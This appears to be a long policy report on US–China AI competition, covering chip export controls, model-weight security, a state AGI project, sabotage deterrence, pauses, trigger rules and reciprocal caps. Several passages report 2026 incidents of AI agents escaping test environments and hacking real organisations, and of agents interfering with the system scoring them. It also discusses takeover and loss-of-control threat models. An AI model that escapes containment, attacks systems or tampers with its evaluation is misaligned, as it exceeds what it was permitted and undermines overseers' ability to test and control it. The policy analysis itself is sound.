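Parrack, of the research group Forethought, argues that the United States can afford to slow frontier development because its real advantage is compute rather than a few months' lead in research. When AI systems do much of the research, the country with more chips can run more of them and more experiments, and so can recover lost ground. One objection Parrack considers is that export controls might fail, in which case the United States would have slowed down and lost its means of catching up.

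Critics usually object that the limits push China to do without American chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the limits to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He sees the same effect in Huawei's sales, which rose to 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026 from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

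Huawei is growing faster than the Institute for Progress expected. By the institute's conversion, five Huawei 910Cs equal one of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. If all 572,000 chips were 910Cs, Huawei would sell the equivalent of about 229,000 Blackwells over the full year, well above the 160,000 in the highest forecast the institute cited. That is still only 3 percent of forecast American production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, a generous assumption, they would have about 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's.

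It is unclear whether selling American chips to China would slow Huawei down. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, points out that after Washington allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip, Beijing told its companies not to buy from Nvidia. It concludes that the American ban had given China the protected market it wanted. But the same facts also support a ban. If Beijing will reserve customers for Huawei whatever Washington sells, American chips add to China's supply without discouraging domestic production. Chinese commentators are also divided. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp that fears Chinese AI will fall badly behind without the best foreign chips.

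The satellite comparison fits the MATCH Act better. The institute thinks China will struggle for years to make advanced chips if it can't get the machines, and cites an analyst who doubts that China can build good versions of one essential type within a decade. Those machines come from Dutch and Japanese companies. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and a company threatened with American penalties has a reason to remove American parts from its products. An earlier text of the bill banned foreign suppliers from servicing restricted machines in China, but Congress has softened it a little to allow servicing with American permission.

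Another objection is that limits on chips make it harder to agree on anything else. The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. According to one work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could see a joint safety rule the same way if the country proposing it was also denying China chips. But Washington could also offer to relax the limits in return for Chinese restraint, an option it would lose by selling the chips.

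On balance, the evidence supports limiting China's access to the best chips and to chipmaking machines, at least until it can supply itself, which Astral Codex Ten expects to take until the 2030s. But these limits don't make AI safer on their own. The United States has restricted chip sales since 2022, and Congress has not used the time to pass a safety law. A president who cites competition with China as a reason to oppose safety rules, and then approves hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies, shrinks the American lead without making AI safer.

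### Weights, secrets and open models

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A rival that stole it would still need chips to run it for many users and to train a successor, so chip export limits reduce the value of a theft but don't prevent it.

A developer can make theft of its model weights slower and easier to notice. If its servers send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte takes 100 days. It can also keep the weights on a few machines, require two people to approve any access, and search for hidden outside connections. These measures slow research too, because engineers normally move models around freely. They matter most for unreleased models, which a rival can't copy by other means such as distillation.

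Methods are harder to protect than weights, because researchers carry them in their heads and a good idea may fit on one page. During the Second World War the United States built the atomic bomb in secret towns, and Soviet spies still got in. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes that AI developers with equally strict security would still have rivals close behind. The leader might therefore have very little time for safety work just before the most powerful systems arrive, so Ord rejects any plan that leaves it until then.

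Strict secrecy also keeps out independent testers and can stop officials from getting honest advice. The United States depends on foreign talent too. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and an increasing number now stay there to work. Barring foreigners from American laboratories might protect some secrets but send the people who would make the next discoveries to China. Restricting who can access model weights loses less talent than a ban by nationality.

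The federal government has tried once to control weights directly. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule on remote access formally repealed it. The Diffusion Rule did not cover open models, so a company that needed a licence to send its weights to China could apparently have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

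That gap reflects an old dispute over open release. Supporters argue that outsiders can study the models, small companies can build on them without paying a large one, and no single company or government controls them. They also argue that if American companies publish nothing, foreign programmers will build on free Chinese models. Opponents reply that nobody can recall a published model, that users can strip out its safeguards, and that a rival gets it free. Companies take both sides, and National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) notes that some consider it irresponsible to publish very powerful future models.

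How much an open American model reduces the US lead depends on what is already available. A model no better than the best Chinese open model gives China almost nothing new. If an American company openly released a model as good as the best closed ones, it would immediately give away the whole US lead in released models, which is about six months or more. A government could therefore review only releases well ahead of anything already public and leave the rest alone. It would still need a separate test for danger, since a model can help someone make a weapon even if a Chinese model already can.

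### Waivers and protected sites

Some proposals give AI developers special treatment because a rival is close. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, from September 2025, would let developers apply to have federal rules modified or waived if they get in the way of their work. This might help a company that wants to try AI in medicine or aviation, where federal agencies regulate heavily. It would do little for the lead in frontier models, because no federal law limits how companies train them. If Congress passes a safety law for frontier developers, it should bar waivers of that law. Otherwise companies could cite competition with China to escape the audits one at a time.

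A special compute zone is a better deal. The government offers a site with quick permits and a connection to the power grid. In return, the developer guards its buildings and networks to a standard meant to stop foreign spies, and may also have to accept government testing. The country gets more compute and better protection for its models. If a zone helped a developer open a large data centre three months early, the time saved could outweigh the delay from a 30-day review of the models trained there, at least for a developer that was short of chips or electricity.

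Joe Biden issued an order along these lines in January 2025, offering federal land for data centres with security conditions attached. Trump revoked it that July and replaced it with an order that focuses on speed. Dropping the conditions takes away much of the government's ability to get security in return, because a developer that already has its permits has less reason to accept costly security. Faster permits also usually give neighbours less time to object to a data centre's noise, water use or demand for electricity, and public opposition already threatens new ones. Clustering data centres in one place makes them easier to guard, but it also gives an enemy a single target.

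### A government project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence as the first recommendation in its report. It wanted the government to give AI companies long-term contracts and to treat their supplies as a defence priority. The report offered little evidence that China had such a programme. This was a serious omission, because the original Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb that Germany never built.

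The closest thing to a state-run AI project in the United States so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the supercomputers and data of the national laboratories for this work. Private companies still build the most capable general models, but Genesis gives the government more experience with AI, as well as guarded sites that it could later use for a larger project.

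The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an example of full state control. It gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissionable material and the plants that made it. Information about bombs or about producing that material was secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government. The maximum penalty for giving it to an enemy was death. A joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. Private companies could not own reactors until a new act allowed it in 1954.

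The law did not preserve the American monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, three years after the law passed, with the help of secrets its spies had stolen during the war. The law also ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped to build the American bomb and then made its own. A similar law for AI might offend the allies whose chipmaking machines and research the United States needs.

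A law like the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would be much harder to apply to AI. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb plants and employed or paid most of the experts. AI companies own their data centres and earn their money from millions of customers, and an army might use the same models for planning that those customers use for office work. Nationalising the companies could disrupt the research the government wanted to protect. Making the material for a bomb also takes large industrial plants, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to bomb material, which is why many proposals borrowed from nuclear policy focus on chips.

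A state-run project could protect its weights with military-grade security, and its managers could stop training without losing customers to a domestic competitor. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams usually mean less danger. But a project created to beat China would be under pressure not to stop, and Beijing would probably take it as proof that Washington wanted dominance. If it were the only project, nobody outside it could build a comparable model to check its claims.

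The greatest danger of a state-run project is that its leaders could use it against their own country. If superintelligence can do what the project's supporters expect, whoever directs it could watch the population, run an army and manage an economy without the cooperation of soldiers or officials, who can now refuse an illegal order. Secrecy would make abuse hard to detect. The 1946 act dealt with a narrower version of this problem by putting civilians in charge and giving a permanent committee of Congress access to the secrets. An AI project would need at least those safeguards. It would also need outside technical experts to check whether anyone had secretly trained the models to serve a particular person or group, and a rule that several officials must agree before the models are used for policing or war. Private control would not fully solve the problem, since a company's chief executive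 is not elected, but several competing companies under a working government would check one another better than a single project would check itself.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival might not wait for such a project to succeed. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (who then ran the data company Scale AI) claim that any state bidding for sole control of superintelligence would provoke sabotage. Rivals would start by spying and secretly damaging training runs, and might end by bombing data centres. They argue that since each side knows this, neither should dare to try. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

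A rough calculation shows when the threat is believable. Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project will bring lasting dominance, r the share of that chance an attack would remove, L the loss from being dominated, and C the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. The attack pays if

q × r × L > C

If q is 20 percent and an attack would halve it, the rival should attack only if the resulting harm to itself would be less than a tenth of L. War between nuclear powers could easily do more harm than that. If q is 2 percent, the limit falls to a hundredth of L. The threat of attack therefore works best against a project that looks likely to succeed very soon, and the rival may not recognise that moment in time.

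The main weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a threat to sabotage AI research is a threat to strike first, at work whose progress is hard to see from outside. In the Cold War, both sides could recognise a nuclear attack, and the threat was to answer it. With AI, a false alarm could start a war, while a well-hidden project could go unnoticed. Sabotage may also only delay a project, because the developer can restore its model from a backup and move to other data centres. Hatz cites a rival proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues that uses deterrence for the opposite purpose, with each country threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks its essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can exist side by side. A credible threat of this kind would stop the threat of sabotage from being credible.

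In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the premise that superintelligence would be decisive, but argue that this is the best reason to avoid a race. In their view, a state has reason to race only if the winner would gain overwhelming power, and that prospect gives its rival reason to start a war to prevent it. Hurrying also makes it more likely that nobody will control the result, and the winning government could escape all democratic limits. They argue that both countries would prefer joint restraint to a race, so the main problem is trust.

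The trap depends on how decisive AI turns out to be. If AI gives a country better weapons and faster growth but not permanent dominance, a rival would be unlikely to risk war to stop it, and coming first would still be valuable. Most of the American debate about China concerns this middle case, in which racing can be rational. The argument also depends on both governments believing in superintelligence at about the same time. A government that believes it can win safely won't be deterred by dangers it doubts. Even a government that wants restraint has to know that its rival isn't continuing in secret.

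Katzke and Futerman's case against racing is more convincing when applied to a crash programme for superintelligence than to competition in general. Limits on chip exports, guarded model weights and secure sites can protect a lead without signalling a bid for dominance, and they remain useful if superintelligence turns out to be far off. A Manhattan-style project is useful mainly if the country can win outright, which is also when a rival has most reason to attack the project and citizens have most reason to fear whoever runs it.

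## Settling governance questions before or after capabilities advance

If a government waits until a superintelligence project has succeeded before deciding who may direct it, the people running the project may no longer have to obey. Other decisions about AI can be delayed with little harm, and some improve with delay because officials learn what the systems do. Whether to settle a question early therefore depends mostly on whether the government could still enforce a later decision.

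### Which answers can wait

Proposals to slow or ban advanced AI repeatedly raise four questions: how safe AI must be, who may control superintelligence, how people and countries should share the wealth and power it brings, and whether AI systems may direct their own development.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider an argument for leaving almost all governance questions until later. If superintelligence turns against its makers, it will take over, and no other preparation will have mattered. If it does what its makers want, they can ask it to solve the remaining problems. Only making it safe would then be urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster.

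Some think that leaving governance questions to a helpful superintelligence fails when a problem arises before that system exists. People with moderately capable AI could seize a government or a company, and nobody else could then ask a later system to restore the balance. They think it also fails when superintelligence arrives too late for people to act on its advice. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate however good the advice, and the officials in office when superintelligence arrives will probably stay there for years.

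The table applies this test to the four questions, with the third split into wealth and power.

| Question | What a late answer could still change | What ends the chance |
|---|---|---|
| How safe is safe enough? | The treatment of the next model | Someone publishes the weights, or the system escapes |
| Who may control superintelligence? | Very little | One group has a system strong enough to defy the government |
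| How do people share the wealth? | Taxes and public spending | The government can no longer collect taxes from the owners |
| How do countries share the power? | Very little | One country has clearly won |
| May AI direct its own development? | Later rounds of research | The research moves faster than people can follow or interrupt |

Experts are far from agreeing on how safe AI needs to be. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. They defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. On average, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing one if companies and governments carried on as usual, and competition between developers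 or states a 16.6 percent chance. Even with practical precautions in place, they gave each of the 24 risks a chance above 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures are beliefs. A $100 billion loss is also far less severe than extinction, to which forecasters in an earlier tournament gave about a 3 percent chance this century. But if the experts are even roughly right, a developer can't claim that its model is safe enough just because it took practical precautions.

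A regulator can revise a safety standard with each new model, so a provisional standard is enough, as long as it exists before the first model that could kill large numbers of people. Limits on who controls superintelligence will be harder to set later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost every American would agree today that no tiny group should be able to take over the government. Once it becomes clear who might gain that power, those people will have reason to resist any limit on it.

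The same reasoning applies between countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 percent chance of having all of it. Suppose the value of a share rises with its square root, so the first tenth is worth much more than the last. If the United States had an 80 percent chance of winning everything, it would prefer any guaranteed share above 64 percent, since 0.8² is 0.64. China, with a 20 percent chance, would prefer any share above 4 percent. Both would gain from any split that gave the United States between 64 and 96 percent. If the American chance rose to 99 percent, the United States would want at least 98 percent, and after winning it would have no selfish reason to share anything. The deal is therefore worth most while the result is uncertain, but MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that neither country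 has a good way to commit itself to keeping the deal later.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city could easily have limited cars in 1900, but nobody then could have foreseen traffic jams on motorways.

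Rules written early can leave gaps. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. Acting late also causes problems, because model weights can't be recalled once they are published.

In one respect, AI is easier to govern than Collingridge's dilemma suggests, because examiners can learn much about a model before any customer uses it. Nobody could have tested the car's effect on cities in a laboratory. But tests reveal abilities, such as skill at hacking, much better than effects that depend on millions of users, such as lost jobs. AI is harder to govern in another respect, because companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars while the abilities of their next models are still unknown. Changing course may therefore already be expensive when a government doesn't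 yet know what it needs to regulate.

Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply, rather than try to forecast better. For AI, that is a reason to hire expert staff, require incident reports and create a legal power to stop a model, even if nobody yet knows exactly what that power will be for.

### Asilomar and the summer of 2026

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with containment rules that were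 stricter for experiments that seemed riskier. Some experiments had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned the plan into guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, when the feared accidents hadn't happened.

Asilomar is the best-known case of researchers making a rule before harm occurred. They didn't know how large the risk was, so they chose a rule that officials could easily loosen. The rule may have prevented an accident, or there may never have been much danger. The biologists had advantages that AI regulators lack. A few public funders paid for most of the work and could enforce the guidelines, and hardly anyone was selling a product yet. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the guidelines did not restrain the secret Soviet weapons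 programme.

In the summer of 2026, AI developers discovered a risk by causing accidents. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was one of several such accidents, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and broken into the real systems of three organisations. Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company after an error in a test setup gave the model internet access.

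In all these cases, a test environment had a route to the internet. No federal law contained an Asilomar-style rule requiring stricter isolation for models that are better at hacking. Such a rule would have dealt with this problem even if nobody had foreseen the particular attacks.

Waiting gave lawmakers much better information. They now know that agents can leave a test and attack real companies, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's agents also tried to interfere with the system that was scoring them. Even so, by December Congress had bills under consideration but had not passed a law. By then the companies had tightened their own safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let in outside evaluators.

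The accidents were also small enough to allow a second attempt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within six to twelve months more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His warning is hard to check, but if he is right, the next such accident could do far more damage than a badly designed rule.

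### The case for settling questions first

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, makes the most demanding version of the case. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. It calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. If losing control would be permanent, there would be no chance to learn from the first mistake.

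The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further because it would ban superintelligence permanently. It would pause development of other advanced AI models only until a new federal department had written rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that companies would then need the department's authorisation to develop those models, and that the department could order a dangerous system off the internet. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

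With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters, and the sponsors' descriptions of it differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that models already on sale fit that description. The release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* describes AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains", which is a much higher bar. Both also cover a system able to disempower humanity. A company at risk of dissolution would have to guess how capable a system it could build without breaking the law.

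Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrict. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current course, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Employees like him see the work firsthand, but a few signatures don't show what most of their colleagues think.

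A narrower bill might achieve much of the same purpose. Crowell & Moring describe plans by Representative Ro Khanna, who also co-sponsored the ban, for a Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI research done by AI with little human involvement, until federal safeguards were in place. The bill directly addresses whether AI may direct its own development, a question that probably has to be settled first. It leaves the rest of AI development alone, so the country would lose less of its lead than under a general pause.

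In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that Anthropic had long tried to invest in safety while building better models, but he no longer thought this was enough. His reasons were the growing use of AI to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn so much from studying existing models.

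He would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and finally seek an arrangement with other governments. Because laws are slow, he wants companies to begin voluntarily. His company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and an orderly slowdown would suit a firm already among the leaders. That is a reason to look closely at any limits the leading companies write for themselves, but it doesn't show whether the extra time would help.

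Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and on whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong, so the odds of disaster aren't fixed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei merely asserts that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If Mowshowitz is right to doubt this, slowing down only postpones the disaster, and the signatories of the Statement have the better policy. Nobody has yet tried to control a superintelligence, so experience can't settle the disagreement.

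### The case for waiting

Early rules can preserve mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. They take this as a reason to get the next one right, but it is equally a reason to be wary of writing permanent rules for a technology nobody has seen. The risk is greater if superintelligence is far away. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though they add that estimates have since moved much earlier.

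Delay also postpones whatever good advanced AI would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everybody, launching it at once lengthens the average life as long as

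(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33 percent.

The useful question is how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk. If p(t) is the risk of disaster after a wait of t years, and people keep dying at today's rate in the meantime, the average number of years left is

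40 × (1 − exp(−t/40)) + 1,400 × exp(−t/40) × (1 − p(t))

The first term counts the years people live while they wait, and the second counts the years they gain if they survive until the launch and it succeeds. The table shows the wait that makes the total largest under Bostrom's starting assumptions, with future years counting as much as present ones.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
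|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is usually pointless if safety work makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very quickly. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing, typically for months or a few years, before deploying the system widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that faster AI progress now could make progress less abrupt in the later, most dangerous period, because fewer easy improvements would remain.

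Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today, so it isn't a complete argument against delay. He showed in earlier work that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes their existence more likely. In a note to the paper's online version, he warns that any overall judgment would have to include other important factors. His plan also relies on somebody being willing and able to pause at the last moment, when the commercial and military rewards of continuing would be greatest.

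A third objection is that the agreement may never come. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that in 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked developers to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they wouldn't. Neither happened. Early in 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei each supported slowing down if others did too, so each was left waiting for the rest. "Broad scientific agreement" could take just as long, because some researchers expect extinction while others dismiss it, and the field may stay divided however good the evidence is.

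The rival may not wait either. Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, though he seemed to be using the word for AI in general. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development and keep it out of global AI governance. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China pull ahead, and wants tighter limits on chips and distillation to prevent that.

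One or two years is longer than the six to ten months by which released American models lead. A gradual slowdown uses up less of that lead than a complete stop does. Take again the follower that is eight months behind, could manage half the leader's speed alone and would draw level 11 months into a complete stop. If the leader works at half speed instead, the lead after t months is

8 × exp(−t/16)

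After two years at half speed, the leader has delayed its own progress by a year and is still almost two months ahead. Delaying progress by two years would take four years at that pace and use up nearly all of its lead. A stronger follower that could move at 80 percent of the leader's speed alone would catch up after about 20 months. So the United States could perhaps manage the shorter of Amodei's delays on its own, if Chinese developers still depend heavily on copying, but probably not the longer one.

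### How far AI moves while a law is being written

At a panel in December, Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year bar on state AI laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith. He also doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within 12 months, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center didn't expect one to be signed in that time.

A rough measure of how much can change comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time. METR estimated in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates are nearer four months. If it doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

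2^(T/d)

| Time that passes | Example | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | The period the panel discussed | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| 18 months | Likely wait for licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months | A two-year legislative process | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 36 months | A three-year freeze on state law | 512-fold | 35-fold |

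If a model could handle one-hour tasks when a three-year freeze began, its successors at the end would handle 512-hour tasks at the faster rate, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. At the slower rate, they would handle 35-hour tasks, which is less than one working week. The two doubling times differ by only three months, but they lead to very different conditions for a law to address.

The extrapolation has other weaknesses. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear measure of success, and succeeding half the time isn't enough for many real jobs. A 64-fold increase in task length doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous, because one new skill in biology could matter more than the ability to do longer programming tasks. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow the trend, while AI that does its own research could speed it up. The measurement also becomes unreliable for the longest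 tasks, since METR has relatively few that take a person more than a working day.

The calculation is still a good argument against writing today's capabilities into a statute or barring the states from acting for a fixed number of years, but it is a weaker argument against legislating at all. A law that requires an agency to test models and empowers it to act on the results will stay useful much longer than one that lists forbidden systems.

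### Rules that take effect at a trigger

A trigger rule is a compromise between acting now and waiting. Legislators agree in advance what must happen if someone observes a specified capability or event. They can debate the consequences before anyone knows which company will face them, and developers carry on as usual if the trigger never occurs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. They argue that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that anything serious is happening. Half is a sensible level because it would give some warning before the fastest changes. If AI does a share f of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is twofold at 50 percent and tenfold at 90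 percent. Deciding what counts as half the labour is harder, because a company would get different answers by counting lines of code, hours of work or wages.

A usable rule has to specify what is measured, what result triggers a requirement, and when that requirement ends. For example, Congress might require people to approve every training run designed by a developer's AI systems once those systems do half of its research, measured in working hours, or once an independent evaluator can no longer rule this out. The requirement could end once the evaluator confirmed that staff understood the changes and could still stop the work. This would slow the developer much less than a ban on using AI for research.

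The trigger also has to come early enough. Suppose that danger begins at a task length D, examiners test every f months, and the rule takes a further L months to have any effect. With a doubling time of d months, the trigger should be no higher than

D / 2^((f + L)/d)

If D is 160 hours, or a month's work, tests take place every six months and the rule takes three months to come into effect, the trigger should be about 34 hours for a doubling time of four months and 66 hours for seven. With monthly tests, the trigger could be 80 hours even if the doubling time is four months. More frequent tests therefore let developers work without restrictions for longer, which is useful to a country with a small lead.

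Choosing who decides that a model has reached the trigger is at least as difficult. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see training as well as finished models, but a company that invites them in could ask them to leave unless the law protects their access. A politician might refuse to recognise a trigger while a rival was close behind. One solution is for the evaluator's finding to take effect automatically unless the Secretary of Commerce publishes reasons for suspending it. The Secretary could still give in to pressure about China, but the decision would be public.

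Tests can overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities. When a model passes nearly every test in a set, examiners can't tell how far its ability exceeds what the tests measure, so the example rule also applies when they can't rule the capability out. Models may also behave differently during a test, and examiners can't assume they will cooperate, since OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with their scoring.

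Even honest tests can leave a lot of doubt. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a chance r of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test with the same probability r. A system with a 10 percent risk then passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. Repeated failures identify the very dangerous systems, so tests like these are good enough to trigger a stop, but passing them is weak evidence that a system is safe. Bostrom finds that using the results to decide whether to launch or wait works better than fixing a date in advance, provided that decision-makers act on them.

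The people subject to a trigger may also remove it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adds safeguards as models reach set levels of capability. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause if safety fell behind, while AI was advancing quickly and competitors had made no equivalent promise. Seven months later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The two decisions are consistent if he thinks restraint works only when others share it, but they also show that a voluntary trigger offers little assurance when keeping it is about to put a company at a serious disadvantage.

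Congress can also repeal a law, but it has to vote in public and usually needs the president's signature. A statute could make quiet changes harder by requiring officials to publish the latest test results before they raise a trigger and to wait 90 days before the change takes effect. Officials should be able to lower a trigger immediately. It will be right to raise some triggers, just as the limits agreed at Asilomar were relaxed when experience suggested that the experiments were safer than biologists had feared. A rival's progress is a different kind of reason to raise a trigger, because it increases what the country could lose by stopping but doesn't make the model safer.

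## Tying national rules to what the rival does

Congress could also write a rule that depends on what the rival does. For instance, it might cap the size of American training runs and let the cap expire if China declined to adopt one. If China openly refused, this rule would put American developers at less of a disadvantage than a permanent unilateral cap would. It works only if American officials can find out what Chinese developers are doing.

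### Three designs

Under a joint rule, both countries agree to the same duties and usually let each other check compliance. Unilateral and reciprocal rules don't require an agreement, though an agreement makes a reciprocal rule easier to run.

| Design | What the country must observe | What it risks if the rival deceives it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Its own lead, so that it knows what it is giving up | Little, because it relies on no promise, but the rival can carry on openly |
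| Reciprocal | Whether the rival meets the stated condition at each review | It keeps its limit while the rival moves ahead, until a review catches the breach |
| Joint | Everything the agreement covers, through declarations and inspections | The same loss, plus whatever the rival's inspectors learned at its own sites |

The loss from deception depends on how often officials check and how well. Suppose the rival breaks its promise on the first day, officials review its conduct every r months, and each review has a chance d of catching the breach. On average the breach then lasts

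r / d months

With a review every six months and an even chance of detection at each, a breach goes undetected for 12 months on average. In the earlier example, a follower that could move at half the leader's speed on its own caught up 11 months into a complete stop, so the United States could lose its whole lead before it noticed the breach. With quarterly reviews that each have a three-in-four chance of detection, the average falls to four months. A cap on the largest runs also gives up less of the lead than a complete stop, because research and smaller runs continue.

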